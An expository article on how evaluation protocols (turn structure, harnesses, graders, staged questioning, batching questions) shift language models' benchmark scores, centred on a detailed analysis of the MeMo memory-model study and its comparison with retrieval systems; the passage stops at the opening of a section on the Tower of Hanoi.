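# How the way a language model is questioned changes its measured accuracy

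## What an evaluation protocol is, and three ways to question a model

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. They usually report the result as one percentage, which depends on both the model and how they question it. They can present a question all at once or over several messages, show or hide the earlier exchange, and give the model a chance to correct mistakes or not. An evaluation's protocol is the full set of rules for questioning the model, from the first prompt to the scoring rule. Two protocols can give the same model scores twenty percentage points apart on the same tasks, and most publications give few details of the protocol they used.

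### How a score comes about

To test a model on a multiple-choice chemistry question, the testers' software puts the question in a prompt, the text that the model receives, which may also include format instructions and a few worked examples. The model's reply can run to several paragraphs, so a program extracts the answer, often by searching for a letter after a set phrase. A model that picks the right letter but words its answer differently can lose the mark. A grader then compares the extracted answer with the key. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a grader as any logic that scores some part of the performance. A grader can be a text comparison, a suite of software tests, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The guide calls each attempt at a task a trial. Replies vary from run to run, so testers often run several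 trials per task and average the scores over trials and tasks.

Accidental flaws enter an evaluation at every step. Anthropic describes one that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify a file path, and the tests check only one particular path, a model can fail without having made a mistake.

Measured accuracy also depends on settings that few people would think of as part of the question. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, divides these settings into benchmark setup (the prompt's wording and the scoring method) and model access (for instance, which company's servers run the model). According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a news report on the same analysis, popular software libraries for running benchmarks differ in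 their prompts and in their default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. One library sets it to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1.0. One model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

B(M, P) denotes the expected score of model M under protocol P, which is the average that testers would approach if they ran P on M repeatedly with fresh tasks of the same kind. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses B(M, H), where H is the harness, the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tools and determines when to stop. (Many papers call it a scaffold.) P includes H as well as the grading rule, the number of trials and whoever asks the questions. A published score is only an estimate of B(M, P), because it comes from a limited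 number of tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, examined how to measure the uncertainty in such estimates in its report AI 800-3, using data from 22 models on three benchmarks.

Now suppose one developer reports 80% for model M₁ and another reports 76% for M₂, on the same benchmark but under different protocols. The gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$B(M_1,P_1)-B(M_2,P_2)=[B(M_1,P_1)-B(M_2,P_1)]+[B(M_2,P_1)-B(M_2,P_2)]$$

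The difference B(M₁, P₁) − B(M₂, P₁) compares the two models under one protocol, which is what a reader of the table wants to know. The difference B(M₂, P₁) − B(M₂, P₂) is the change in M₂'s score when the protocol changes from P₂ to P₁. A reader cannot separate the two differences using the table, because nobody ran M₂ under P₁.

Published tables usually name the model M but leave out most of the protocol P. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the run. The missing settings were mostly simple ones, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. For benchmarks that test agents (models that act through tools over many steps), no record gave the limits on the run.

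The protocol can also change within one company. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post whose writer also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, traces how Anthropic ran that benchmark of 500 software repairs. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it three tools. It tested Claude 4 on all 500, without the planning tool and with reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. The differences between those scores therefore reflect changes in protocol as well as improvements in the models.

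### The choices inside a protocol

Seven of the choices in P govern the questioning itself.

- The number of turns, a turn being one message to the model and its reply. Benchmarks differ widely here: in a survey of multi-turn work, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, list MT-Bench at two turns per dialogue and WebLINX at an average of 43.
- The history, meaning the part of the earlier exchange that the model receives again at the next turn. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software must resend whatever the model is to know. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five models that answer questions about images, with and without the running dialogue. With it, one measure of invented content rose by 11.7 points, and coverage of what the images contained fell by 5.7.
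- When the information arrives. Models do markedly worse when the same task reaches them in pieces, as the experiments behind *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) gave 13 models a request complete in one turn or at the end of a conversation, and the conversation lowered accuracy for some pairings of model and task and raised it for others.
- Who chooses the next question: a script, a person, a simulated user (a language model that plays the person), or a program that is itself trying to solve the task.
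- Feedback, which is any information about an earlier answer that the model gets before it answers again. It can be an error message, a bare "wrong, try again", or nothing.
- When the exchange stops. Most protocols set a budget, a limit on turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money or time per task. Some let the model or the questioner stop sooner.
- Which answer gets the mark. Anthropic takes an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials. If the rule demands success on all three of three trials, it scores 0.75³, about 42%. If one success in three is enough, the same agent scores 1 − 0.25³, about 98%.

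The harness determines several of these at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines it as three procedures. The first builds the context that the model receives at each step (instructions, tool descriptions, history). The second carries out the model's action, collects the result and updates the state. The third determines when to stop. Editing any of these procedures changes P, even though the model stays the same.

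### One question under three protocols

*MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two models. The smaller one has learned the contents of a document collection. The larger one, the questioner, has no access to the documents and must get the answer by asking the smaller one. Accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 33% to 54% across three ways of asking, with both models unchanged.

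An invented question illustrates the differences. *In which town was the botanist born who catalogued the mosses of Skerrow Island and later lost an election for mayor?* Answering takes two steps, identifying the botanist from the clues and then finding the botanist's birthplace. Suppose the documents mention two people who catalogued those mosses: Tomas Reve, born in Ostrand, and Ilse Marrant, born in Velden. Only Marrant ran for mayor.

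In single-turn evaluation, the questioner sends all its questions before it receives any reply, so it cannot follow up. Suppose it sends three: who catalogued the mosses, which botanists have lost an election for mayor, and where the botanist who did both was born. The answering model replies "Reve and Marrant", "Marrant" and "I don't know". The questioner can now infer that the person is Marrant, but it did not have the name when it wrote its questions, and it cannot send another to ask where Marrant was born. It also cannot rephrase a question that got no useful answer, or probe two replies that contradict each other. It gets the birthplace only if the answering model both identifies the botanist and recalls the town in its reply to the compound question.

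Unstructured multi-turn evaluation removes that restriction. The exchange runs over several turns with no fixed stages, and after each reply the questioner decides whether to ask more or to answer. Once it has two names, it can ask whether Reve ever ran for mayor, and then where Marrant was born. But without set stages, the questioner can also answer too hastily. It might take Reve, the first name in the reply, ask for his birthplace and answer "Ostrand" with most of its budget unused. It can also wander off topic and use up many turns on the history of moss collecting.

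Structured multi-turn evaluation divides the exchange into fixed stages, each with its own purpose, prompt and turn budget. Quek and colleagues use three. In the first, the questioner asks separate questions about the clues. In the second, it only narrows down the candidates, until one person remains or the budget for that stage runs out. In the third, it asks about the person it has settled on and then gives its answer. In this example, the questioner would learn in the second stage that Reve never stood for mayor, and the prompt would already contain the name Marrant by the third.

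The stages also restrict the questioner. It must use some turns to find the person, and those turns are wasted if the question has no person in it ("why did the expedition turn back?"). If it settles on Reve, every later question is about the wrong man unless the protocol has a rule for changing the name, such as the one Quek and colleagues added.

### Reasoning inside a turn, and conversations written in advance

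Many current models reason at length before they reply, sometimes over thousands of words that the user never reads, and all of this reasoning belongs to one turn. Under a single-turn protocol, a reasoning model that had learned the documents could therefore answer the botanist question by working out that the person is Marrant and then recalling Velden. It could not receive anything further from the questioner during that turn, such as a new clue, a correction or a sign that its guess was wrong. The amount of reasoning is a separate setting from the number of turns and is often adjustable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to report it alongside the results.

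Turns are even harder to count with agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, counts everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message as one turn, even if the model calls tools and receives results many times in between. If each message to the model counts as the start of a turn, every tool result starts a new one. A coding task can therefore be a single turn for the user and a hundred turns for the model. The tool results also give the model new information from outside, as the replies about Reve and Marrant did.

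The term "multi-turn" also covers two different tests. In one, the testers prepare the earlier messages in advance, often including the assistant's side, and the model writes only the last reply. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of this kind with up to eight user messages, and another model supplied the earlier replies. The final request made sense alone, so the testers could also give it to the model without the conversation. GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% of comparisons with a reference answer when it got the request alone, and 83.5% when the request came at the end of a conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose from 16.3% to 18.7%. A language model picked the winners, so these figures measure preferences, not accuracy on checkable answers.

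Every model in that design gets the same history, so differences in score cannot come from differences in the conversation. However, the design does not show how a model handles its own mistakes. In a reactive conversation, each new message depends on the model's last reply, as in both multi-turn versions of the botanist question. In an intermediate form, the user's messages are fixed but the history contains the model's own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* takes the user's messages from finished conversations and measures how much of the model's later behaviour comes from its own accumulated replies.

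Reactive conversations are harder to mark because nobody knows beforehand what will come up. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested translation systems in six-turn conversations. Two general language models scored about 16 points higher than in the single-turn test, while NLLB, a dedicated translation model, scored 4.5 points lower. A follow-up found that most of these differences came from how the researchers had written the checklist for marking the conversations, rather than from the conversations being longer.

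### Part of the test or part of the system

B(M, P) is ambiguous because the protocol can count as part of the test or as part of the system being tested. More data cannot resolve this, because the answer depends on what the number is used for.

The designers supplied part of the solution when they wrote "find the person first" into the protocol. Someone who wants to know what the smaller model has learned about botanists would count that instruction as help from the examiner, because the questioner and its stages are measuring equipment. For a library that plans to install both models, the questioner and its stages are part of the product, so the instruction counts as something the system does well.

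Zhang and colleagues observe that people treat the same agent score as a property of the model when comparing papers, of the benchmark when tracking the field's progress, and of the whole agent when deciding what to deploy. They argue that only the last interpretation is well defined. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) likewise treats agent scores as results for a model and a harness together, and calls for reports to identify both.

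In practice, P often includes both parts of the test and parts of what is being tested. To compare harnesses, *MedicalHarness* held the tasks, model version, context window and deadline fixed, but let each harness keep its own prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping. The deadline was therefore part of the test, while the stopping rules were part of what it measured. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring criteria for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model is capable of. In that case, a table can properly rank two models that were deliberately given different prompts, comparing B(M₁, P₁) with B(M₂, P₂).

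## One system measured under all three protocols

Quek and colleagues ran both models of their MeMo system under all three protocols on three benchmarks, so we can work out how much of each score came from the questioning. The executive model asks the questions, and the memory model has learned the documents. In this comparison, the executive model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the memory model was a retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Both are open models from Alibaba, with 32 and 14 billion parameters.

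### The memory model and the benchmarks

Another model generates the training data from the documents, writing roughly 660,000 to 1.6 million question-answer pairs per benchmark. The researchers then train the memory model to produce each answer from its question alone. The memory model has no access to the documents during the test, so any information it has about them is in its weights.

In some of the training pairs, the question lists a person's attributes and the answer names the person. Quek and colleagues added these pairs to counter the reversal curse, a weakness in which a model that has learned "Ilse Marrant was born in Velden" often cannot answer "Who was born in Velden?" The structured protocol relies on these pairs when the executive model tries to get a name from a set of clues.

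The first benchmark, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), has 830 questions about obscure facts and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents to search. The MeMo test used 300 of those questions and 3,541 documents, about half of which contain evidence. It also used 293 questions from NarrativeQA about ten long books and film scripts, and 1,000 questions from MuSiQue that each link two to four facts from Wikipedia. A Gemini model marked every final answer right or wrong.

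Without documents or a memory model, the executive model answered 0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, 5% of NarrativeQA and 17% of MuSiQue. With exactly the right documents in its prompt, it reached 80%, 51% and 63%. The protocol could therefore affect accuracy more on BrowseComp-Plus, where the gap was 80 points, than on the other two, where it was 46.

### How the executive model asks

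The structured protocol opens with grounding, the stage in which the executive model asks separate questions about the clues. Grounding has a budget of one interaction. The executive model sends all the questions together, and the memory model answers each one without seeing the others.

Entity identification, which narrows down the candidates, has up to seven interactions. If the executive model finds no candidates, it skips the last stage and answers from the grounding replies. Otherwise it moves on to answer seeking, where it has up to eight interactions to ask about the entity it has chosen. An interaction can include several questions, so these limits apply to rounds of questioning, not to the number of questions.

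Three helper functions support the last two stages:

- A tally counts, for each candidate, the questions that the memory model could not answer. The software puts the tally into every identification prompt. In the botanist example, Tomas Reve would sink down the list each time the memory model had nothing on his supposed run for mayor.
- If identification ends without a confirmed entity, a second function passes on the highest-ranked candidate, and the next prompt labels it a best guess.
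- The third lets the executive model switch to another entity during answer seeking. The software then marks the new entity as unconfirmed.

The executive model runs at a temperature of 0.4 in the first two stages, 1.0 during answer seeking so that its questions vary more, and 0.3 for the final answer. The memory model's temperature stays between 0.1 and 0.3.

The two simpler protocols reuse parts of this design. In the single-turn version, the software drops any reply that expresses uncertainty, and then the executive model answers. In the unstructured version, the executive model receives all the questions and replies so far and can send several new questions at each turn, for up to 15 or 50 turns.

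In the overview of their code, Quek and colleagues describe the single-turn version as the executive model working without the memory model. This appears to be a labelling mistake, because the executive model alone got nothing right on BrowseComp-Plus, while the single-turn version got about a third of the questions right.

### What follow-up adds and what stages add

The table gives accuracy in percent, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

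| Protocol | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 32.56 ± 1.58 | 24.80 ± 0.20 | 37.57 ± 1.15 |
| Unstructured, 15 turns | 47.33 ± 0.88 | 26.73 ± 2.17 | 40.13 ± 1.12 |
| Unstructured, 50 turns | 48.67 ± 1.00 | 27.19 ± 0.71 | 40.57 ± 0.31 |
| Structured, 7 + 8 turns | 54.22 ± 0.84 | 26.39 ± 1.75 | 48.30 ± 1.25 |
| Structured, 7 + 15 turns | 51.44 ± 2.41 | 27.76 ± 0.20 | 47.57 ± 0.95 |

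The unstructured protocol allows 15 turns, and the structured one allows 7 + 8, or 16 in total if the grounding turn counts. Because the two allow almost the same number of turns, the difference in accuracy between them is a fair estimate of how much the stages add. The difference between the single-turn protocol and the unstructured one estimates how much the ability to follow up adds.

On BrowseComp-Plus, follow-up added 14.8 points and the stages added another 6.9. On MuSiQue, follow-up added only 2.6 points and the stages added another 8.2. An evaluator who tried only unstructured follow-up on MuSiQue would have concluded that extra turns hardly matter there and missed about three quarters of the total gain.

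Neither follow-up nor the stages had much effect on NarrativeQA. Follow-up added 1.9 points, and the stages took away 0.3, which is one question out of 293. All four multi-turn scores on that benchmark are within 1.4 points of each other, or about four questions. In the study's main results, what appears to be the same 7 + 8 setup scored 26.85%, compared with 26.39% here, so repeating the measurement changed the score by more than the stages did.

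Chance variation between runs cannot explain the gains from the stages on the other two benchmarks. With three runs per condition, the gain on BrowseComp-Plus is 6.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, and the gain on MuSiQue is 8.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. These standard errors do not include sampling error in the choice of questions, which matters when comparing models.

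### Why more turns stopped helping

Raising the unstructured protocol's limit from 15 turns to 50 gained 1.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus and less than half a point on each of the others. Quek and colleagues conclude that repeated questioning is not enough by itself, and that questions with several linked facts need an explicit step for identifying who or what they are about.

That may well be right, but the plateau could also have another cause. The executive model can use up to fifty turns, but it can stop as soon as it judges that it has enough information. If it usually stops after six or seven, raising the limit has no effect, and the plateau is due more to early answers than to useless questions. Stages would help in either case by making the model look for the entity before answering and by keeping its questions focused. Counting the turns it used would show which problem was more common.

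The researchers have more direct evidence for NarrativeQA. In their logs, the executive model rarely used the identification stage, probably because questions about a novel's plot seldom depend on working out who an unnamed person is. This mostly wasted the seven identification turns, leaving eight useful turns compared with fifteen in the unstructured protocol. When the researchers raised the answer-seeking budget to fifteen turns, accuracy rose from 26.39% to 27.76%, above both unstructured scores. The explanation fits the logs, but the rise amounts to four questions, and the 7 + 8 runs differed from one another by more than that.

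The same increase in budget lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.7 on MuSiQue. Quek and colleagues suggest three ways extra turns can reduce accuracy. A wrong reply from the memory model enters the list of known facts, and later questions may then build on it. Each turn is also another chance to use the switching function and abandon the right entity for a wrong one. When the executive model writes its answer, it has to pick the correct facts from a larger set that contains more errors.

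Even a small risk per turn would be enough for extra turns to lower accuracy. If each answer-seeking turn had a 1-in-200 chance of permanently replacing the right entity with a wrong one, the chance of having lost the right entity would be about 4% after eight turns (1 − 0.995⁸) and about 7% after fifteen (1 − 0.995¹⁵). If the executive model had already found most of the useful facts by the eighth turn, the later turns would lower accuracy more than they raised it.

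However, the measured decline is weak evidence for any of this. On BrowseComp-Plus the drop of 2.8 points has a standard error of about 1.5, and on MuSiQue the drop is smaller than its standard error. Seven more turns brought no visible benefit on these two benchmarks.

The researchers also argue that a stronger executive model would avoid such mistakes, because keeping track of entities and facts takes good reasoning. They point out that accuracy rose on all three benchmarks when Gemini 3 Flash replaced Qwen as the executive. But Gemini ran only under the structured protocol, so we can't tell from its results whether it handles extra turns better. Gemini also had more relevant knowledge to begin with. Without documents, it answered 41.8% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, against Qwen's 17.0%, a lead of 25 points. With the memory model attached, the lead shrank to 12 points.

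### How far the comparison isolates the stages

Holding both models fixed is the comparison's main strength. It doesn't isolate the division into stages, though, because the structured protocol also has its own prompts, temperatures and helper functions. The tally of unanswered questions could probably help an unstructured conversation too. To find out how much the stages contribute by themselves, someone would have to run them without the helpers, or give the helpers to the unstructured version. Until then, the 6.9 and 8.2 points belong to the whole package. (Other experiments on breaking questions into parts are the subject of the next section.)

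The training also favours the package, because the description-to-name pairs teach the memory model the same task it performs in the identification stage. When Quek and colleagues retrained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter memory model without those pairs, its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 42.9% to 39.1%. Removing the pairs also halved the training data, so either change could have caused the drop. A memory model that learned the documents in another way might gain less from being asked to identify someone.

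The researchers chose the turn budgets without systematic tuning, and say that other settings might do as well with fewer tokens. This makes it less likely that they fitted the 7 + 8 split to the test questions, but nobody knows how close it is to the best split. A 3 + 12 split, for example, might have suited NarrativeQA better.

They also reported results from the best training epoch (a full pass through the training data) and used that version of the memory model under every protocol. Picking a version by its test score inflates the score a little. If they picked it by its score under the structured protocol, the choice also slightly favors that protocol, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 7 or 8 points.

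The largest gap in the evidence is that only one executive model, Qwen2.5-32B, was tested under all three protocols, and it is weak by current standards. The comparison doesn't show whether a stronger model would keep its own list of candidates and not need the stages, or follow the stages more faithfully and gain more from them.

### The ranking against retrieval

The study's main results compare MeMo with systems that search the documents and paste the best passages into the executive model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The simplest, BM25, matches words, while NV-Embed-V2 compares numerical representations of what the question and the passages mean. A fourth competitor, Cartridges, loads a trained substitute for the documents into the executive model, and its scores were all low (0%, 4% and 9%).

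The strongest system was HippoRAG 2, which *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced for questions that link several facts. A language model first extracts short statements from every passage, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello", and the software joins them into a graph. For each question, the system finds the closest statements, uses a language model to filter out irrelevant ones, and spreads weight outwards through the graph to rank the passages. When asked which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in, it retrieved the passage about Montebello, although the question doesn't contain that name. A single search can therefore sometimes find a passage that would otherwise require a follow-up search.

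With Qwen as the executive model, HippoRAG 2 scored 56.11% on BrowseComp-Plus, 21.39% on NarrativeQA and 42.17% on MuSiQue. Under the structured protocol, MeMo scored slightly lower than HippoRAG 2 on BrowseComp-Plus and higher on the other two. Under the single-turn protocol, MeMo was far behind on BrowseComp-Plus and ahead only on NarrativeQA. With fifty unstructured turns, it scored 40.57% on MuSiQue, so it ranked first on that benchmark only under the structured protocol.

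Splitting the gap between the systems, as in the formula for B(M, P), shows how much of it comes from the protocol. All figures are in percentage points, and positive numbers favour MeMo.

| Benchmark | MeMo single-turn minus HippoRAG 2 | MeMo's gain from the structured protocol | MeMo structured minus HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | −23.55 | +21.66 | −1.89 |
| NarrativeQA | +3.41 | +1.59 | +5.00 |
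| MuSiQue | −4.60 | +10.73 | +6.13 |

The two single-round setups match only approximately. MeMo's executive model sends several small questions in its single turn and gets short answers back, while HippoRAG 2 searches with the original question and returns whole passages.

All the evidence suggests that HippoRAG 2 had no chance to search again, and the table would be misleading if it had. Quek and colleagues gave each retrieval method up to nine passages per question, or fewer if the text did not fit the executive model's context window, and they describe no second search. On their project page, they contrast their protocol with "single-turn RAG" and "single-pass RAG systems". The scripts they list in their code overview cover MeMo's three protocols and two reference conditions, one with the right documents supplied and one with none, but no retrieval methods. The main results therefore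 compare MeMo, which had up to 16 rounds, with systems that had one.

The comparison is reasonable as one between finished products, since HippoRAG 2's designers meant it to search only once. But the results cannot show that a memory model holds the contents of the MuSiQue documents in a more useful form than a search index does, because MeMo's advantage on MuSiQue appears only with the extra rounds and stages.

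Other experiments suggest that retrieval would also have gained from extra rounds. For example, *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) combined HippoRAG 2 with IRCoT, a method in which the model alternates between writing a step of reasoning and searching again. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks tested, and it rose more on MuSiQue than on the easier HotpotQA. A gain of just over six points would erase MeMo's lead on MuSiQue with Qwen.

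The limits of a single search are even clearer on BrowseComp-Plus, because Chen and colleagues designed it for models that search repeatedly. When they gave BM25 the whole question as one query, its top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents. OpenAI's o3 wrote its own queries for the same BM25 and searched 26 times per question on average. It found 57% of the evidence documents and answered 49% of the questions correctly. In the MeMo study, BM25 with Qwen and one search scored 1.11%.

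Qwen might not have done nearly as well as o3 even if it had been free to search again. In the same experiments, the newer Qwen3-32B scored 3.49% with BM25 and averaged less than one search per question, despite a prompt telling it to use the tool. A weak questioner may need a staged protocol to make any use of extra rounds. The most informative missing run is therefore HippoRAG 2 under MeMo's structured protocol, with the same executive model and budgets.

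The test also favours retrieval because its collection of 3,541 documents, half of them relevant, is far easier to search than the original 100,195. Quek and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 62% with no irrelevant documents to 56% with one for every relevant document and 51% with two. MeMo's accuracy was about 54% with either none or one. HippoRAG 2 could easily lose its narrow lead on that benchmark in a larger collection.

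With Gemini as the executive model, MeMo came first on all three benchmarks, but by very different margins. On BrowseComp-Plus it beat HippoRAG 2 by 66.67% to 66.33%, a difference of one question out of 300 in a single run. On MuSiQue it led by 3.2 points, about half its lead with Qwen, so an even smaller gain from repeated searching would cancel it. On NarrativeQA it scored 53.58%, against 26.62% for NV-Embed-V2 and 23.21% for HippoRAG 2. Gemini also scored 26.62% with no documents, so the passages those two systems retrieved evidently gave Gemini very little help with whole books. Extra searches would have to more than double either system's accuracy to match MeMo's.

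## Breaking a question into stages

Quek and colleagues' comparison could not separate the effect of the stages from that of the prompts and helper functions used with them. Other researchers have tested splitting tasks into steps with tighter controls.

Splitting a question can raise accuracy in several ways. In the botanist question, each sub-question was easier than the whole, a later one could use the name Marrant, and the questioner could rule out Reve before asking for the birthplace.

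### The arithmetic of steps

Suppose a question takes three steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and all three steps must be right, the model answers 0.8³, or about 51%, of such questions correctly. Splitting the question into three prompts raises that figure only if it makes the individual steps more reliable or lets someone check a step and repeat it.

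With a perfect check and one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail. Each step is then right 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time, and the model answers the whole question correctly 0.96³ = 88% of the time.

Real checks miss errors and also reject some correct answers. Let d be the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and f the share of right answers that it rejects by mistake. The first answer is right and accepted with probability 0.8(1 − f). The check forces a retry with probability 0.8f + 0.2d, and the retry is right 80% of the time. Adding these up gives the accuracy of one step:

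$$0.8(1-f)+0.8(0.8f+0.2d)=0.8+0.16(d-f)$$

A check that catches half the errors and never rejects a right answer raises accuracy from 80% to 88% on each step and from 51% to 68% on the whole question. The total stays at 51% if the check accepts every answer or rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, and it falls if the check rejects right answers at a higher rate. These figures assume that the retry has an independent 80% chance of being right. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from retrying, even with a perfect check.

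For longer tasks, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. A model that gets each step right with probability p finishes t steps with probability pᵗ, so its chance of finishing falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.9%, through 693. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. (In practice, errors left in the history can cause further errors, which a later section covers.)

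Voting can replace the check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.8 and k = 3, voting gets each step right 98.5% of the time, and all three steps right 95% of the time. But on a hard step, where the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 23%.

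### Do current models still need the help?

Breaking a question into stages spread in 2022 as a way of writing prompts. In least-to-most prompting, the model splits a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order. In self-ask, it writes follow-up questions and answers them before giving a final answer. IRCoT applied the same idea to document search, and researchers later combined it with HippoRAG 2.

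The paper that introduced self-ask also described a compositionality gap. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) defines this as the difference between a model's accuracy on a whole question and the product of its accuracies on the separate parts. If the product is 51% and the model scores 40% on the whole question, the gap is 11 points. The gap did not shrink in larger models.

Reasoning models now break problems into stages without being told to, so giving them stages to follow may be redundant. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six benchmarks, with no documents to consult, in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026). They wrote and checked a plan for every question. For example, the plan for finding which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital is to identify the founding members, then their capitals, then the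 northernmost of those.

In the direct condition, the model received only the question. In the assistive condition, it received the whole plan in one prompt and answered every sub-question in one reply. In the incremental condition, each sub-question was a separate call with the earlier answers filled in, and the prompt included neither the original question nor the other steps. The table gives the average change from the direct condition in percentage points, weighting each model and benchmark equally.

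| Models | Whole plan in one prompt | One call per sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters | +10.9 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 | −0.7 | −3.4 |

The results behind the averages differ widely between benchmarks. With separate calls, Qwen2.5-72B gained 29.3 points on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, but only 3.2 on MuSiQue. GPT-5.1 gained 2.4 points on Bamboogle and lost 7.8 on MuSiQue.

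Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to carry out these steps internally. That would explain why the stages don't help these models, but not why they lower their accuracy. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 gained 0.4 points when it received the same plan in one prompt, so the plan itself did no harm. The loss more likely comes from answering each step separately, because a model that sees only "What is the capital of X?" cannot use the rest of the original question to notice that X is wrong. The three strongest models also differ from the other six in size, knowledge and training, so the experiment can't show that reasoning makes the stages unnecessary.

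The case for searching in several rounds is stronger, because reasoning can't supply a document that the model has never seen. But repeated searching seems to help even when the evidence is already complete. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions that link up to four facts. They first removed questions that the models could answer from memory. In one condition, the model received all the right passages at once, which came to only about 750 tokens for a four-step question. In the other, it searched, revised its hypothesis and searched again until it chose to stop or ran out of steps.

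Repeated search scored up to 25.6 points higher than the first condition. Missing evidence can't explain the gap, because the passages in the first condition already contained the answer. Models without built-in reasoning gained most, which suggests that part of the benefit came from having to work through the problem in writing. Some newer models often skipped the search loop and scored below their predecessors. Because the baseline was a perfect search, the experiment doesn't measure how much repeated search adds to one ordinary search.

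### Many questions in one prompt

An evaluator can also do the opposite and put several unrelated questions into one prompt. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models this way on seven benchmarks, rotating the questions so that each appeared once in every position. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% whether it got one question or up to twelve. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, its score fell from 81.7% with one question to an average of 52.5% with two to five.

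Putting several questions in one prompt also revealed a gap between models that had scored similarly. On MATH500, two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 93.0% and 94.6% with one question per prompt, but 66.8% and 89.0% with several. Raising the reply limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made almost no difference, so the lower scores weren't simply due to replies being cut off.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, traced much of the loss in accuracy to shorter reasoning. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts when asked each one alone. They measured its accuracy on these single questions again in fresh runs, then combined the questions into longer prompts. With k questions in a prompt, the reasoning per question shrank to roughly k to the power −0.54 of its original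 length, or about 29% for ten questions.

Reasoning shrank by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions. Easy questions could still be answered with less, but errors began to appear on those that needed long reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on GPQA-Diamond with ten questions per prompt, all of which it had reliably solved when asked one at a time. With six questions per prompt that weren't selected this way, it fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. So the effect is small for a strong model with a moderate number of questions per prompt, but R1 Qwen 7B fell from 49.1% to 23.6% in the same six-question test.

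*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025), however, found that putting up to 15 questions in a prompt for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%. Reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710. Part of the gain arose because shorter reasoning prevented some failures to answer. When given one question, a model sometimes kept rechecking a correct answer until it hit its token limit, and the researchers marked the missing answer wrong.

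Their results for individual tasks are less reliable than the averages. They list DeepSeek-R1 at 42% on a mathematics benchmark where Pan and colleagues measured 97%, and some columns appear to have been swapped. A swap would not change the averages, but they combine tasks that need long reasoning with many that don't.

MeMo's single-turn protocol mostly avoids this problem, because the memory model answers each question separately.

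### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, a dispute began over what happens when a single reply must contain hundreds of dependent steps. In the puzzle Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

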